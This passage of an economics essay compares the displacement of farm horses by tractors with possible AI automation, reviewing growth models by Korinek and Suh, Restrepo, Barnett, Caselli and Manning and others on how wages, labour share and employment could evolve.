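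Breeders reacted long before farmers retired their animals. Raising a horse to working age took about three years, so breeding paid only if a grown horse sold for more than it had cost to rear. Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of price to rearing cost "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares an asset's market price with the cost of replacing it. They find that a lasting 10 percent fall in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to horses by about 7 to 9 percent. If rearing costs 150 dollars in the example above, breeding stops paying once a year's work is worth less than 115 dollars, but farmers do better to keep the horses they have until that value falls below 100 dollars.

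The decline of working horses looked slow because farmers kept using the animals they already had. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new farm power capacity in most years, but they still supplied 60 percent of the power in use in 1930. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. An occupation can shrink in the same way if employers keep their existing staff but stop hiring.

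Tractors also made horses cheaper to use for a while. As demand for horses fell, their price fell too, and land that had grown oats and hay became available for other crops, which reduced the cost of feed. Caterpillar dealers in California sent trade-in horses to the South to avoid flooding the local market. In one group of southern states, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Cheap horses delayed the tractor in the South but couldn't stop it, because even the owner of a free horse has to pay for feed, shelter and care, and care becomes more expensive as farm wages rise.

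### Comparative advantage did not save the horse

Horses kept a comparative advantage in some tasks throughout this period. Suppose a horse can plough one acre or haul four loads a day, while a tractor can plough eight acres or haul 16 loads. The tractor gives up half an acre of ploughing for each load it hauls, and the horse gives up a quarter of an acre, so the horse has the comparative advantage in hauling.

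The tractor could haul the horse's four loads in a quarter of a day, so if the tractor costs 8 dollars a day, the horse's work is worth up to 2 dollars a day. If the horse's upkeep is 1 dollar for each day worked, it is worth keeping. If cheaper manufacturing lowers the tractor's cost to 3 dollars a day, the horse's work is worth at most 75 cents a day, and the farmer is better off without the horse. The most the horse's work can be worth is the wage ceiling from the discussion of compute, and its upkeep is the floor. The farmer stops keeping the horse when the ceiling falls below the floor, even though its comparative advantage in hauling has not changed.

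Growing demand for power didn't help either. Olmstead and Rhode estimate the pulling power available on US farms.

| Year | Total farm power (millions of horsepower) | Animals' share (percent) | Power from animals (millions of horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 19.5 | 100 | 19.5 |
| 1920 | 23.5 | 89 | 21.0 |
| 1930 | 27.5 | 60 | 16.5 |
| 1940 | 38.6 | 35 | 13.6 |
| 1950 | 62.6 | 12 | 7.7 |
| 1960 | 89.3 | 3 | 3.0 |

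These columns match the formula $H = sW$ from the discussion of the lump of labour. The total amount of power farmers wanted, $W$, grew more than fourfold in fifty years, so the amount of pulling to be done was not fixed. But the horses' share, $s$, fell much faster over the same period. In the 1910s the growth in $W$ still outweighed the fall in $s$, so animals supplied more power in 1920 than in 1910.

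### Were engines closer substitutes for horses than AI is for people?

Maxwell Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) accepts that horses lost their jobs to engines but argues that people differ from horses in important ways. The first is that he thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one could replace the other at the same rate in every task, because engines were roughly 100 times better at all of them. AI is much more uneven. It might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. That would leave people room to specialise, and more AI would then raise the amount each person could produce.

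The history of the tractor doesn't support his account of engines. Olmstead and Rhode describe horses and tractors as imperfect substitutes for the first few decades. Early petrol tractors were huge and could plough and harrow, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, the first general-purpose tractor that could, went on sale in 1924. Rubber tyres, which arrived on new tractors in 1932, made hauling practical. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms that had tractors still kept horses or mules. The horse's remaining advantages kept it necessary for about thirty years while engineers removed them one by one, and by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

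Tabarrok's other evidence is that workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under two. This is a weak guide to AI, because both groups are people and companies can't manufacture more of either. He also concedes that higher output per person doesn't guarantee higher wages, because AI could make the things people produce so plentiful that their prices fall further than output rises.

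Critics reply that the ability to copy AI matters more than the exact pattern of its strengths. Engine makers could add engines much faster than breeders could raise horses. The number of US tractor manufacturers rose from six in 1905 to 186 in 1921, and in January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his bestselling model from $625 to $395. Wherever an engine was even slightly cheaper than a horse, manufacturers could build enough engines to take over that work. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI system in minutes. Like Barnett's similar point about wages, this reply is strongest if compute becomes plentiful.

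Tabarrok says he would worry if AI stopped getting more intelligent while robots improved quickly, because robots would then take over the physical work in which people have their largest relative advantage, without adding much to growth. He thinks this is possible but unlikely. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2015 that no robot could sort a bowl of coins as well as an average child, and they correctly doubted that machines would take over from human labour within a decade. But robots could also narrow the gap with people in physical work while AI keeps getting more intelligent. People would then lose much of the specialisation that Tabarrok relies on, and his case would rest on faster growth raising the demand for their work.

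### Can people use the new tools?

Tabarrok also argues that people benefit from technology in a way that horses couldn't, because a horse can't drive a tractor. Machines let each farmer produce so much more that farmers still earn a good living, even though food has become far cheaper. He expects people to move up similarly to more abstract work, directing AI systems as a professor runs a research lab.

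Horses did benefit from some technology. A horse could tow about 50 times as much on a canal as it could pull along a road, and selective breeding made American farm horses heavier and stronger in the late nineteenth century. These improvements raised the value of a horse's work for as long as new equipment needed a horse to pull it, but the tractor replaced the horse.

The tractor did need a driver, which is a real difference between horses and the farmers of 1920. Even so, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had reduced the number of farm workers needed by at least 1.7 million, more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Those workers could look for factory and office jobs that tractors couldn't do. Whether people keep benefiting from new tools depends on whether the tools still need them. Someone who directs an AI system is in the driver's position now,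 but would be in the horse's position if another AI system could do the directing better and more cheaply.

### Do owners' incomes create work for people?

Tabarrok's remaining argument is that people own the machines. When engines made farming and transport more productive, the extra income went to people, who mostly spent it on things that horses couldn't supply. If AI makes society richer, its owners and customers will have more money, and he expects them to spend much of it on goods and services that people provide. He points out that Google made many people more productive, but they spend little of the gain on Google and more on things like restaurants and health care, where automation has made less progress.

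This is a better argument than the one about tools, because it explains where demand for human work might come from. But owning machines and earning wages are separate sources of income. People will spend their dividends on human work only if it is cheaper than machine work or if they prefer a person to do it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century but did almost nothing for horses. They think the wish to deal with other people is the strongest reason human labour won't soon disappear. People's preferences also protect horses, on a smaller scale. The United States had 5.3 million horses and related animals in 1999, more than in 1960, and nearly all were for recreation.

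Leontief used a prosperous Iowa farm family to show how workers can benefit from machines when they own them. The family once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Fifty years later the farm ran on machinery, and they worked far fewer hours. Their earnings from labour might even have fallen, but income from their equipment more than made up for it. Conversable Economist points out that the example omits the roughly 90 percent of the family's neighbours who had left farming.

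Few people own that much. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014, and the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of any society generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth. Most people would therefore need some way to acquire a share of the machines before owning them could replace a lost wage.

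### Votes, property and choice

Horses had no property, no vote and no say in their work, so their welfare depended entirely on their owners. Many farmers kept old animals after buying a tractor, and in 1940 federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. But farmers who no longer needed horses stopped paying for new ones, so the population shrank.

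People are in a much stronger position than horses. They can save, inherit, strike, change occupation, refuse a bad job, or vote for governments that share out income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the example of Alaska, where voters approved a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was 1,884 dollars in 2014. They add that people can revolt. A fall in the value of human labour needn't leave people destitute, so the fate of the horse population is a poor forecast of human welfare.

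The differences between people and horses don't change what an employer gains from an hour of someone's work when a machine can do the same work for less. Owning shares, for example, doesn't make a person's labour worth more. One difference may even push wages down further. Breeders raised fewer horses when prices fell, which limited the fall, but the number of people looking for work shrinks much less in response to lower wages.

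Voters can ban machines from certain jobs or require a human to be present, and employers would then have to hire people for that work. A minimum wage wouldn't do this, because it raises the price of labour without making employers need it more.

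## Wages in models where machines can do every task

Farmers gave up their horses once a horse's work was worth less than the cost of keeping it. To study whether human wages could fall that far, economists use growth models in which machines can eventually do every task, since no such economy exists yet. The forecasts range from wages that rise forever to wages too low to buy enough food, mainly because the models make different assumptions about what stays scarce.

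Nearly all models in which machines can do every task assume that people accept whatever wage employers offer. Everyone therefore keeps working even when wages collapse, so the results concern wages rather than employment.

### Wages can peak before machines can do everything

In Korinek and Suh's ranking of tasks by compute, machines can do every task below a certain limit, and the limit rises as technology improves. Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks below the limit, $K$ the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers. On any task below the limit, a machine and a worker get through the same amount. Output is then

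$$Y = A\left[K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,\Phi^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} + L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,(1-\Phi)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $A$ is the general level of productivity and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. Competition drives the wage to what one more worker would add to output:

$$w = A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{Y\,(1-\Phi)}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}.$$

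Automation raises the wage by increasing $Y$ and lowers it by shrinking $1-\Phi$, the share of tasks that only people can do. As that share shrinks, more workers crowd into each remaining task, and the machines spread out over more tasks. At some point each remaining task has as many workers as each automated task has machines. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine, and some people go back to doing automated tasks alongside machines. This happens when

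$$\Phi = \frac{K}{K+L}.$$

From then on, output is simply $A(K+L)$ and the wage is $A$.

One of their examples has ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2. With $A$ set to 1, the formulas give these results.

| Tasks machines can do (percent) | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100 |
| 80 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91 |
| 82 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84 |
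| 85 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 91 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold as machines take over the first 82 percent of tasks, then fall back to their starting level by the time machines have taken over 91 percent. At that point, only people can do the remaining 9 percent.

Korinek and Suh place the past two centuries on the rising part of this curve. An economist looking back from the 82 percent mark would see that wages had risen through every wave of automation, and the only warning would be a modest fall in the labour share.

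### The race between automation and investment

The table holds the number of machines fixed. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them, which makes workers scarce again and raises wages. Korinek and Suh describe the wage as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of machines.

They first suppose that tasks have no maximum complexity, so that some always remain for people. Each year machines take over a constant fraction $m$ of the tasks that only people could do. Let $g$ be the rate at which the stock of machines can grow in the long run, which depends on how productive machines are and how much people save. Wages then grow at the rate

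$$
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{m}{1-\sigma} & \text{if } m \le (1-\sigma)\,g,\\[2ex]
\dfrac{g-m}{\sigma} & \text{if } (1-\sigma)\,g < m \le g,
\end{cases}
$$

and if $m$ is greater than $g$, they fall to $A$ and stay there.

With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, $g$ is 18 percent a year and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2 percent. Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9 percent, when wages grow by 18 percent a year. At 15 percent, wage growth is down to 6 percent, and above 18 percent wages collapse. When automation runs at between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share heads towards zero. (The published proposition has it heading towards one in this case, which its own growth rates rule out.)

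If tasks do have a maximum complexity, no amount of investment saves the wage. Even with unlimited machines, it can't exceed

$$w^{*} = A\,(1-\Phi)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, this wage limit is $100A$ when machines can do 90 percent of tasks and $10{,}000A$ when they can do 99 percent, but it drops to $A$ once machines can do every task.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. The wage starts at about 1.4 in the model's units. In a collapse, it falls to 0.5, a little over a third of its starting level.

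In the "business-as-usual" scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent, as they did over the past century. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, collapse before automation is complete, and stay low while output grows by 18 percent a year. The aggressive scenario reaches full automation in five years, and wages collapse after about three. The 20-year and five-year timelines come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

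In the remaining scenario, a burst of rapid automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse as in the aggressive scenario, but by about year nine investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again, and wages start to grow. A sudden fall in pay could therefore be temporary or permanent, depending on the complexity of the tasks that machines still can't do, which nobody knows.

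In one of Korinek and Suh's extensions, workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Those whose skills machines have overtaken earn only $A$, while a shrinking group at the top earns ever more. In another extension, machines also do research, which raises $A$, so wages can recover even after full automation. A government could also keep wages growing by holding automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would have to start doing so after year 14, and the country would eventually give up nearly all of the output that full automation could have produced.

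### Pay equal to the compute a person saves

Restrepo assumes that AGI has arrived, so that machines can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which may include hospitality, the arts and judicial work, can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. He proves that machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

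People and machines can end up doing the same task, even though comparative advantage suggests that each should specialise. In the earlier example, the letter-writer can produce one design or eight letters an hour and the AI system can produce 20 designs or 40 letters, so the person has the comparative advantage in letters. Suppose customers always order one design and one letter together, which makes both tasks bottlenecks. If the AI only drew and the person only wrote, the person's 64 letters in an eight-hour day would limit the business to 64 orders, however many AI systems the owner bought. The owner therefore has the AI write letters too.

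| AI systems | Orders filled a day | Orders lost if the person left | Person's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 128 | 21.3 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,088 | 21.3 | 2 |
| 100 | 10,688 | 21.3 | 0.2 |

The person still specialises, spending all day on letters, which saves 1.6 hours of AI time. An AI system can fill 21.3 orders in 1.6 hours, so in a competitive market the person's daily pay is the value of 21.3 orders.

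The same logic gives Restrepo's general result. Let $Q$ be total compute, $p$ the output that a unit of compute yields, $H_s$ the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ the compute needed to replicate one of them. When machines can do all the work and all of it is a bottleneck, output and wages converge to

$$Y = p\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right), \qquad w_s = p\,c_s.$$

After AGI, compute and people add to output separately, whereas before AGI each made the other more productive. The wage equals $ph$, the ceiling from the discussion of compute. People doing supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than $ph$, because otherwise employers would automate the work.

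Falling compute prices could in principle lower the wage ceiling to any level, but in this model they stop falling once compute can do all the bottleneck work. From then on, doubling compute doubles output, so each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Better software doesn't lower pay either if it improves AI equally at everything, because $p$ then rises by the same factor that $c_s$ falls. If the AI in the example became ten times faster at both goods, the person would still add 21.3 orders. Software that improved only the AI's letter-writing would reduce the person's pay.

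Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to grow, and the labour share falls towards zero. The labour share can't exceed the human share of total computing power, counting both brains and computers. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second, that all the world's computers perform about $10^{21}$, and that they might eventually perform $10^{54}$. At the lower estimate for the brain, eight billion people have about 80,000 times as much computing power as the world's computers today, but they would have a negligible share of the total if computers reached $10^{54}$. Today's ratio is very uncertain, since a machine may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

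### Above which starting point?

Restrepo also proves that average wages stay above their pre-AGI level. People could always produce as before in a zone without AI. If a small, representative group could earn more there than outside, the economy would be using its workers inefficiently, which competition prevents. The letter-writer, who could fill 7.1 orders a day alone, earns the equivalent of 21.3 orders a day with AI.

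Restrepo's guarantee that AGI won't leave workers worse off than in a world without machines is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no compute, and people do everything. Korinek and Suh's wage after a collapse is exactly $A$, which is also what a worker would earn with no machines. But people today work with a great deal of machinery and earn far more than they could without it, so this guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee that AGI won't cut today's wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers lose almost two-thirds of their starting pay when the wage falls to $A$.

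The path of wages during the transition also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, total wages rise smoothly, and workers move gradually out of each task as machines take it over. If compute is plentiful and automation has to wait for better algorithms, wages jump up and down. Workers whose last task is hard to automate earn a large premium because they are scarce, and lose it when an algorithm for that task arrives.

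When AGI also does research in Restrepo's model, productivity grows with compute and multiplies everyone's output. His equations then imply that wages keep rising, although the labour share still goes to zero. So the claim that wages stagnate under AGI depends on technology having otherwise stopped improving.

### Land and energy

A zone without AGI would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that his guarantee fails if anything besides compute and human skill limits output, and Barnett's pessimism starts from that possibility.

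Barnett uses a standard production function, in which output depends on labour, capital and land:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}D^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1.$$

Here $L$ includes AI workers as well as people, $D$ is land or any other input that investment can't increase, and the wage is $aY/L$. Suppose $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1. If AI multiplies the labour force by 1,000 while buildings, roads and other capital stay the same, the wage falls by 94 percent. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, the wage falls by half, because a thousand times as many workers and machines share the same land.

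Barnett thinks a shortage of capital could make wages crash soon after AGI, because companies can add computing hardware much faster than they can build railways or factories. But AI could also speed up construction and research. In this example, doubling $A$ would offset the loss from land. He finds it plausible that innovation will keep wages up for many years.

He doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, AI workers and capital keep growing while land doesn't, and wages fall. In an economy of humans, starvation eventually stops the fall by shrinking the workforce, which makes labour scarcer. If AI workers need less energy than people, they would keep working at wages too low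 for people to survive on.

In Barnett's function, land alone lowers wages very slowly as labour and capital grow. With the same numbers and no innovation, labour and capital would have to increase about 600-trillion-fold to cut wages 30-fold. Wages would fall faster if other inputs were poor substitutes for land, because landowners would then take a growing share of income. The function gives the direction of wages but no dates, so it is not the source of Barnett's one-in-three odds that wages will be below subsistence by 2045. He says those odds also reflect the chance that regulation or a preference for human workers will hold wages up.

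Fixed inputs also discourage investment in Korinek and Suh's model. As machines multiply, each one earns less, until building more is no longer profitable. Automation then overtakes investment even if some tasks always remain for people. With minerals at a 10 percent share of output in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. With the parameters of the other simulations, the wage eventually settles at 0.14, compared with 0.5 after a collapse without the fixed input.

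Restrepo has two replies. The first is that AGI should help to expand the supply of land and energy. The second is that even if it doesn't, wages and income from land will together be higher than before, and we own the land "just as we own labor". But a tenant with only labour to sell could still lose, because the higher total includes income from land.

### The case that machines raise wages

Economists have a strong argument that better machines raise wages, and it doesn't rely on history. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who was also thinking about horses. Suppose that making one unit of a good takes $\ell$ hours of labour and $k$ units of capital, and that the good sells for 1. Competition drives the price down to the cost, so

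$$w\,\ell + (1+r)\,k = 1,$$

where $r$ is the interest rate. If $\ell$ is 0.5, $k$ is 0.4 and $r$ is 5 percent, the wage is 1.16. A better machine that reduces $k$ to 0.3 raises the wage to 1.37. A machine that replaces half the labour but needs more capital, so that $\ell$ is 0.25 and $k$ is 0.6, raises it to 1.48. As long as the interest rate stays the same, owners of capital can't keep the gain, because anyone can build more machines and compete with them. Labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of, so workers receive what is left.

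*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) extended the result to many goods and many kinds of worker. It found that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data suggest they have. New technology is unlikely to reduce every worker's wage, though some groups can lose. The 2017 working version adds that all workers gain if they can move freely into whichever occupations pay best.

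The result needs competitive markets, constant returns to scale (so that doubling every input doubles output) and a constant interest rate. For an economy with one good, write $\theta$ for the state of technology and $F$ for total output. The gain to workers is then

$$L\,\frac{dw}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} - K\,\frac{dr}{d\theta}.$$

If the interest rate doesn't change, the last term is zero and workers receive all the gain from better technology. If the interest rate rises, owners of capital take some of the gain, and they can take more than all of it, in which case wages fall. In Simon's equation, the labour-saving machine raises the wage to 1.48 at an interest rate of 5 percent but reduces it to 0.64 at 40 percent.

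Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why technology would raise interest rates, but faster growth is one, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and so demand a higher return. After full automation in Korinek and Suh's simulations, output grows by 18 percent a year and the return on capital after depreciation is 40 percent, up from about 6 percent at the start. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo were working on a model in which the result fails because capital is harder to expand.

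Full automation also breaks the result's assumption that nobody can produce more labour. If robots can do whatever people do, investors can add labour as easily as any other machine. Caselli and Manning acknowledge this and calculate that in the long run wages would fall to zero, as would all prices, which they call "total abundance". Living standards can't be inferred from a zero wage when prices are also zero. They add that the economy couldn't reach this state instantly, so studying the effect on workers requires a model of the transition. Their theorem is good evidence about automation that still needs people, including most uses of AI today, but it can't establish what happens once automation no longer needs them.

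### A smaller share of a larger output

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share can raise wages. They prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, and that further automation would therefore raise wages there. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

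The wage can rise while the labour share falls. In the table for Korinek and Suh's example, the wage rises from 6.6 to 6.8 as the labour share falls from 91 to 84 percent. The estimates are less secure than this general point, because they depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked and therefore on the unit of measurement. Counting capital in thousands of dollars rather than dollars appears to turn the estimated US gain into a loss. The wage must also reach zero when the labour share does, so at some point further falls in the share must reduce pay.

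Mookherjee and Ray describe an economy in which people can keep adding to the machines they own but can't copy their own skills. Capital therefore accumulates, automation spreads gradually and the labour share approaches zero without reaching it, but real wages may rise indefinitely.

Farboodi and colleagues are less hopeful about wages. In their model, AI learns from the data that workers produce. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy needs more of the work that machines do badly. This raises demand for workers, but the extra work also produces more data for machines to learn from. The shortage of this work therefore helps wages for a while but makes them stagnate in the long run.

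### Fewer jobs at good pay

In the other models, work loses value while everyone stays employed. In Edhan and Hellman's *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), jobs disappear instead, and pay in the remaining ones holds steady or rises.

If a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks, the chance that it still needs one is $1-\beta^{\tau}$, where $\beta$ is the share of all tasks that machines can do and $\tau$ is the number of core tasks in the job. This formula treats the core tasks as a random selection of all tasks.

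| Tasks machines can do (percent) | Jobs with 1 core task still needing a person (percent) | Jobs with 5 core tasks (percent) | Jobs with 20 core tasks (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 67 | 99 |
| 90 | 10 | 41 | 88 |
| 95 | 5 | 23 | 64 |
| 99 | 1 | 5 | 18 |

If most jobs combine many tasks, the number of jobs hardly changes for a long time and then drops quickly. Actual employment would probably fall earlier, because an employer with ten workers who each have one task left could merge those tasks into one job. The tasks in a job also tend to be similar, so machines may learn them at about the same time.

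Total pay depends on whether AI makes people more productive at their remaining tasks faster than it takes tasks away. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding AI workers without automating further tasks lowers total human pay only if AI and human work are close enough substitutes. If capital receives a third of income, for example, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work has to be above three.

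Workers' savings help to finance automation, so falling pay may limit it. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can go beyond this limit when the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for further investment. Automation may then continue even if the next step reduces total output, because it shifts income towards those owners.

### What the models imply for job counts

When wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, workers leave the tasks that machines take over and find others, including some that machines can also do. If workers change workplaces to do this, the job cuts and additions appear in gross job flows but cancel out, leaving total employment unchanged. The churn argument's forecast that new jobs will replace the lost ones is then correct, even though pay has fallen by almost two-thirds. Job counts would reflect the fall in pay only if people refused to work for so little,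 or if a minimum wage made it illegal to hire them at that wage.

| Model | Assumption about human tasks | Wage path | Labour share | What job counts would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Some tasks always remain, and investment keeps up with automation | Rises indefinitely | Settles at a steady level | Full employment |
| Korinek and Suh, both AGI scenarios | Machines can do every task by a fixed date | Rises, then collapses before that date | Falls towards zero | Full employment, unless people refuse the low wage |
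| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation | Machines take over most tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapses, then recovers | Falls sharply, then partly recovers | Full employment, with many people changing tasks |
| Restrepo | Machines can do every task, but may leave some supplementary work to people | Converges to the value of the compute a person saves; the average stays above that of an economy without compute | Falls to zero | Full employment |
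| Barnett | AGI can do every task, and land and energy are fixed | May rise for years, then falls, possibly below subsistence | People's part shrinks as AI workers multiply | Jobs for anyone who accepts the wage, which may not cover food |
| Caselli and Manning | People remain the only input that investors can't produce | The average rises, though some groups may lose | Can rise or fall | Full employment, except for any group whose wage falls to zero |
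| Autor and Kausik | People keep part of the work | Rises until the labour share passes its best level | Falls | Nothing, since the model takes hours worked as given |
| Mookherjee and Ray | Machines gradually replace people, who can't copy their own skills | May rise indefinitely | Falls to zero | Gradual displacement |
| Edhan and Hellman | Jobs need a person until machines can do all their core tasks | Pay in the remaining jobs may hold or rise | Shrinks as people's tasks disappear, unless AI makes people much more productive | Little change for a long time, then a steep fall |

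## Reasons some work may stay human

In most of the growth models where wages collapse for good, machines end up doing every task. A defender of the churn argument can reply that this will never happen, because some tasks may stay too hard for machines, people may refuse to hand over others, and teams of people may outperform machines that beat each member individually. These replies give up the argument's unstated premise, because they make job creation depend on which tasks machines can do and are allowed to do. The number of workers protected, and their pay, would also vary greatly depending on which reply is right.

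### Tasks that machines do badly

The computer on an office desk has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The economist Charles Jones makes this point in an article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). He attributes the gap to "weak links", tasks that limit output however well everything else goes. One of his examples in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a single seal failed.

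Suppose twenty people run a clinic where every treatment needs both assessment and nursing, and each person gets through one unit of either in an hour. With $a$ units of assessment and $b$ units of nursing, the clinic completes

$$Y = \frac{1}{1/a + 1/b}$$

treatments an hour. The elasticity of substitution here is one half, so extra assessment makes up poorly for missing nursing. If a treatment is worth 80 dollars and ten people do each task, the clinic completes five treatments an hour and can pay everyone 20 dollars. Then machines take over assessment, and all twenty people move to nursing.

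| Machine assessment (units an hour) | Treatments an hour | People's share of income (percent) | Hourly pay (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| 180 | 18 | 90 | 65 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The first machines double the clinic's output without raising anyone's pay, because half the income goes to the machines' owners. As machines improve, assessment becomes so cheap that almost all the income goes to nursing. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Benjamin Jones argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that workers do better when machines far outperform them. He points out that corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about 4 dollars, mostly because of the labour in transport, processing and shops.

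The table assumes that the former assessors can nurse as well as anyone. English farm labourers rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took their winter work, and Benjamin Jones notes that places with more alternative jobs saw few riots. The effect also differs between occupations. Radiologists do much more than read scans, and Charles Jones observes that they are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Charles Jones expects Uber drivers to lose out, because AI can take over their whole job.

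Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much weak links could hold back a whole economy. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share $s$ of spending, and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, is 0.3, perfectly automating a third of the economy, about half of all paid work, would raise output by only 18 percent. If $\sigma$ is 0.75, output would more than triple. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on $\sigma$, which economists can only estimate.

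Wages also depend on how long some tasks still need people. Once machines can nurse as well as people, the cost of renting them limits nurses' pay. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. In their simulations, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero if 3 percent of tasks always need people, but rises to 100 percent if machines learn every task. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, the two scenarios look the same for about 75 years, so a long record of rising wages is compatible with either.

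The evidence on timing is mixed. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a set of comments on Restrepo's paper, cites an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. The analysis found that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the price of a given level of AI performance on Epoch AI's benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year, a drop that would take almost four years if the price halved annually.

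Thompson and colleagues also cited ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules, as a task that might need vastly more compute. The best AI score at the time was 16 percent, compared with 62 percent for the average person. About a year later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Physical and personal work, such as night shifts in a care home, may well stay human for longer because it is much harder for AI to practise than puzzles. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts that the economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, because he expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones assumes.

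### Customers who want a person

Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people although machines could do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep workers scarce and so keep everyone's wages up. This requires people to keep more than 9 percent of all tasks when there are ten machines per worker, and more than 1 percent when there are a hundred.

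This result assumes the reserved tasks are essential, but many human services aren't. A hotel that prefers a pianist but will settle for a recording can switch when pianists become expensive. It will pay at most the cost of the recording plus the extra value its guests place on a live performance. If compute would otherwise cap the pianist's wage at 3 dollars an hour and guests value the live performance at an extra 20, the pianist can earn up to 23.

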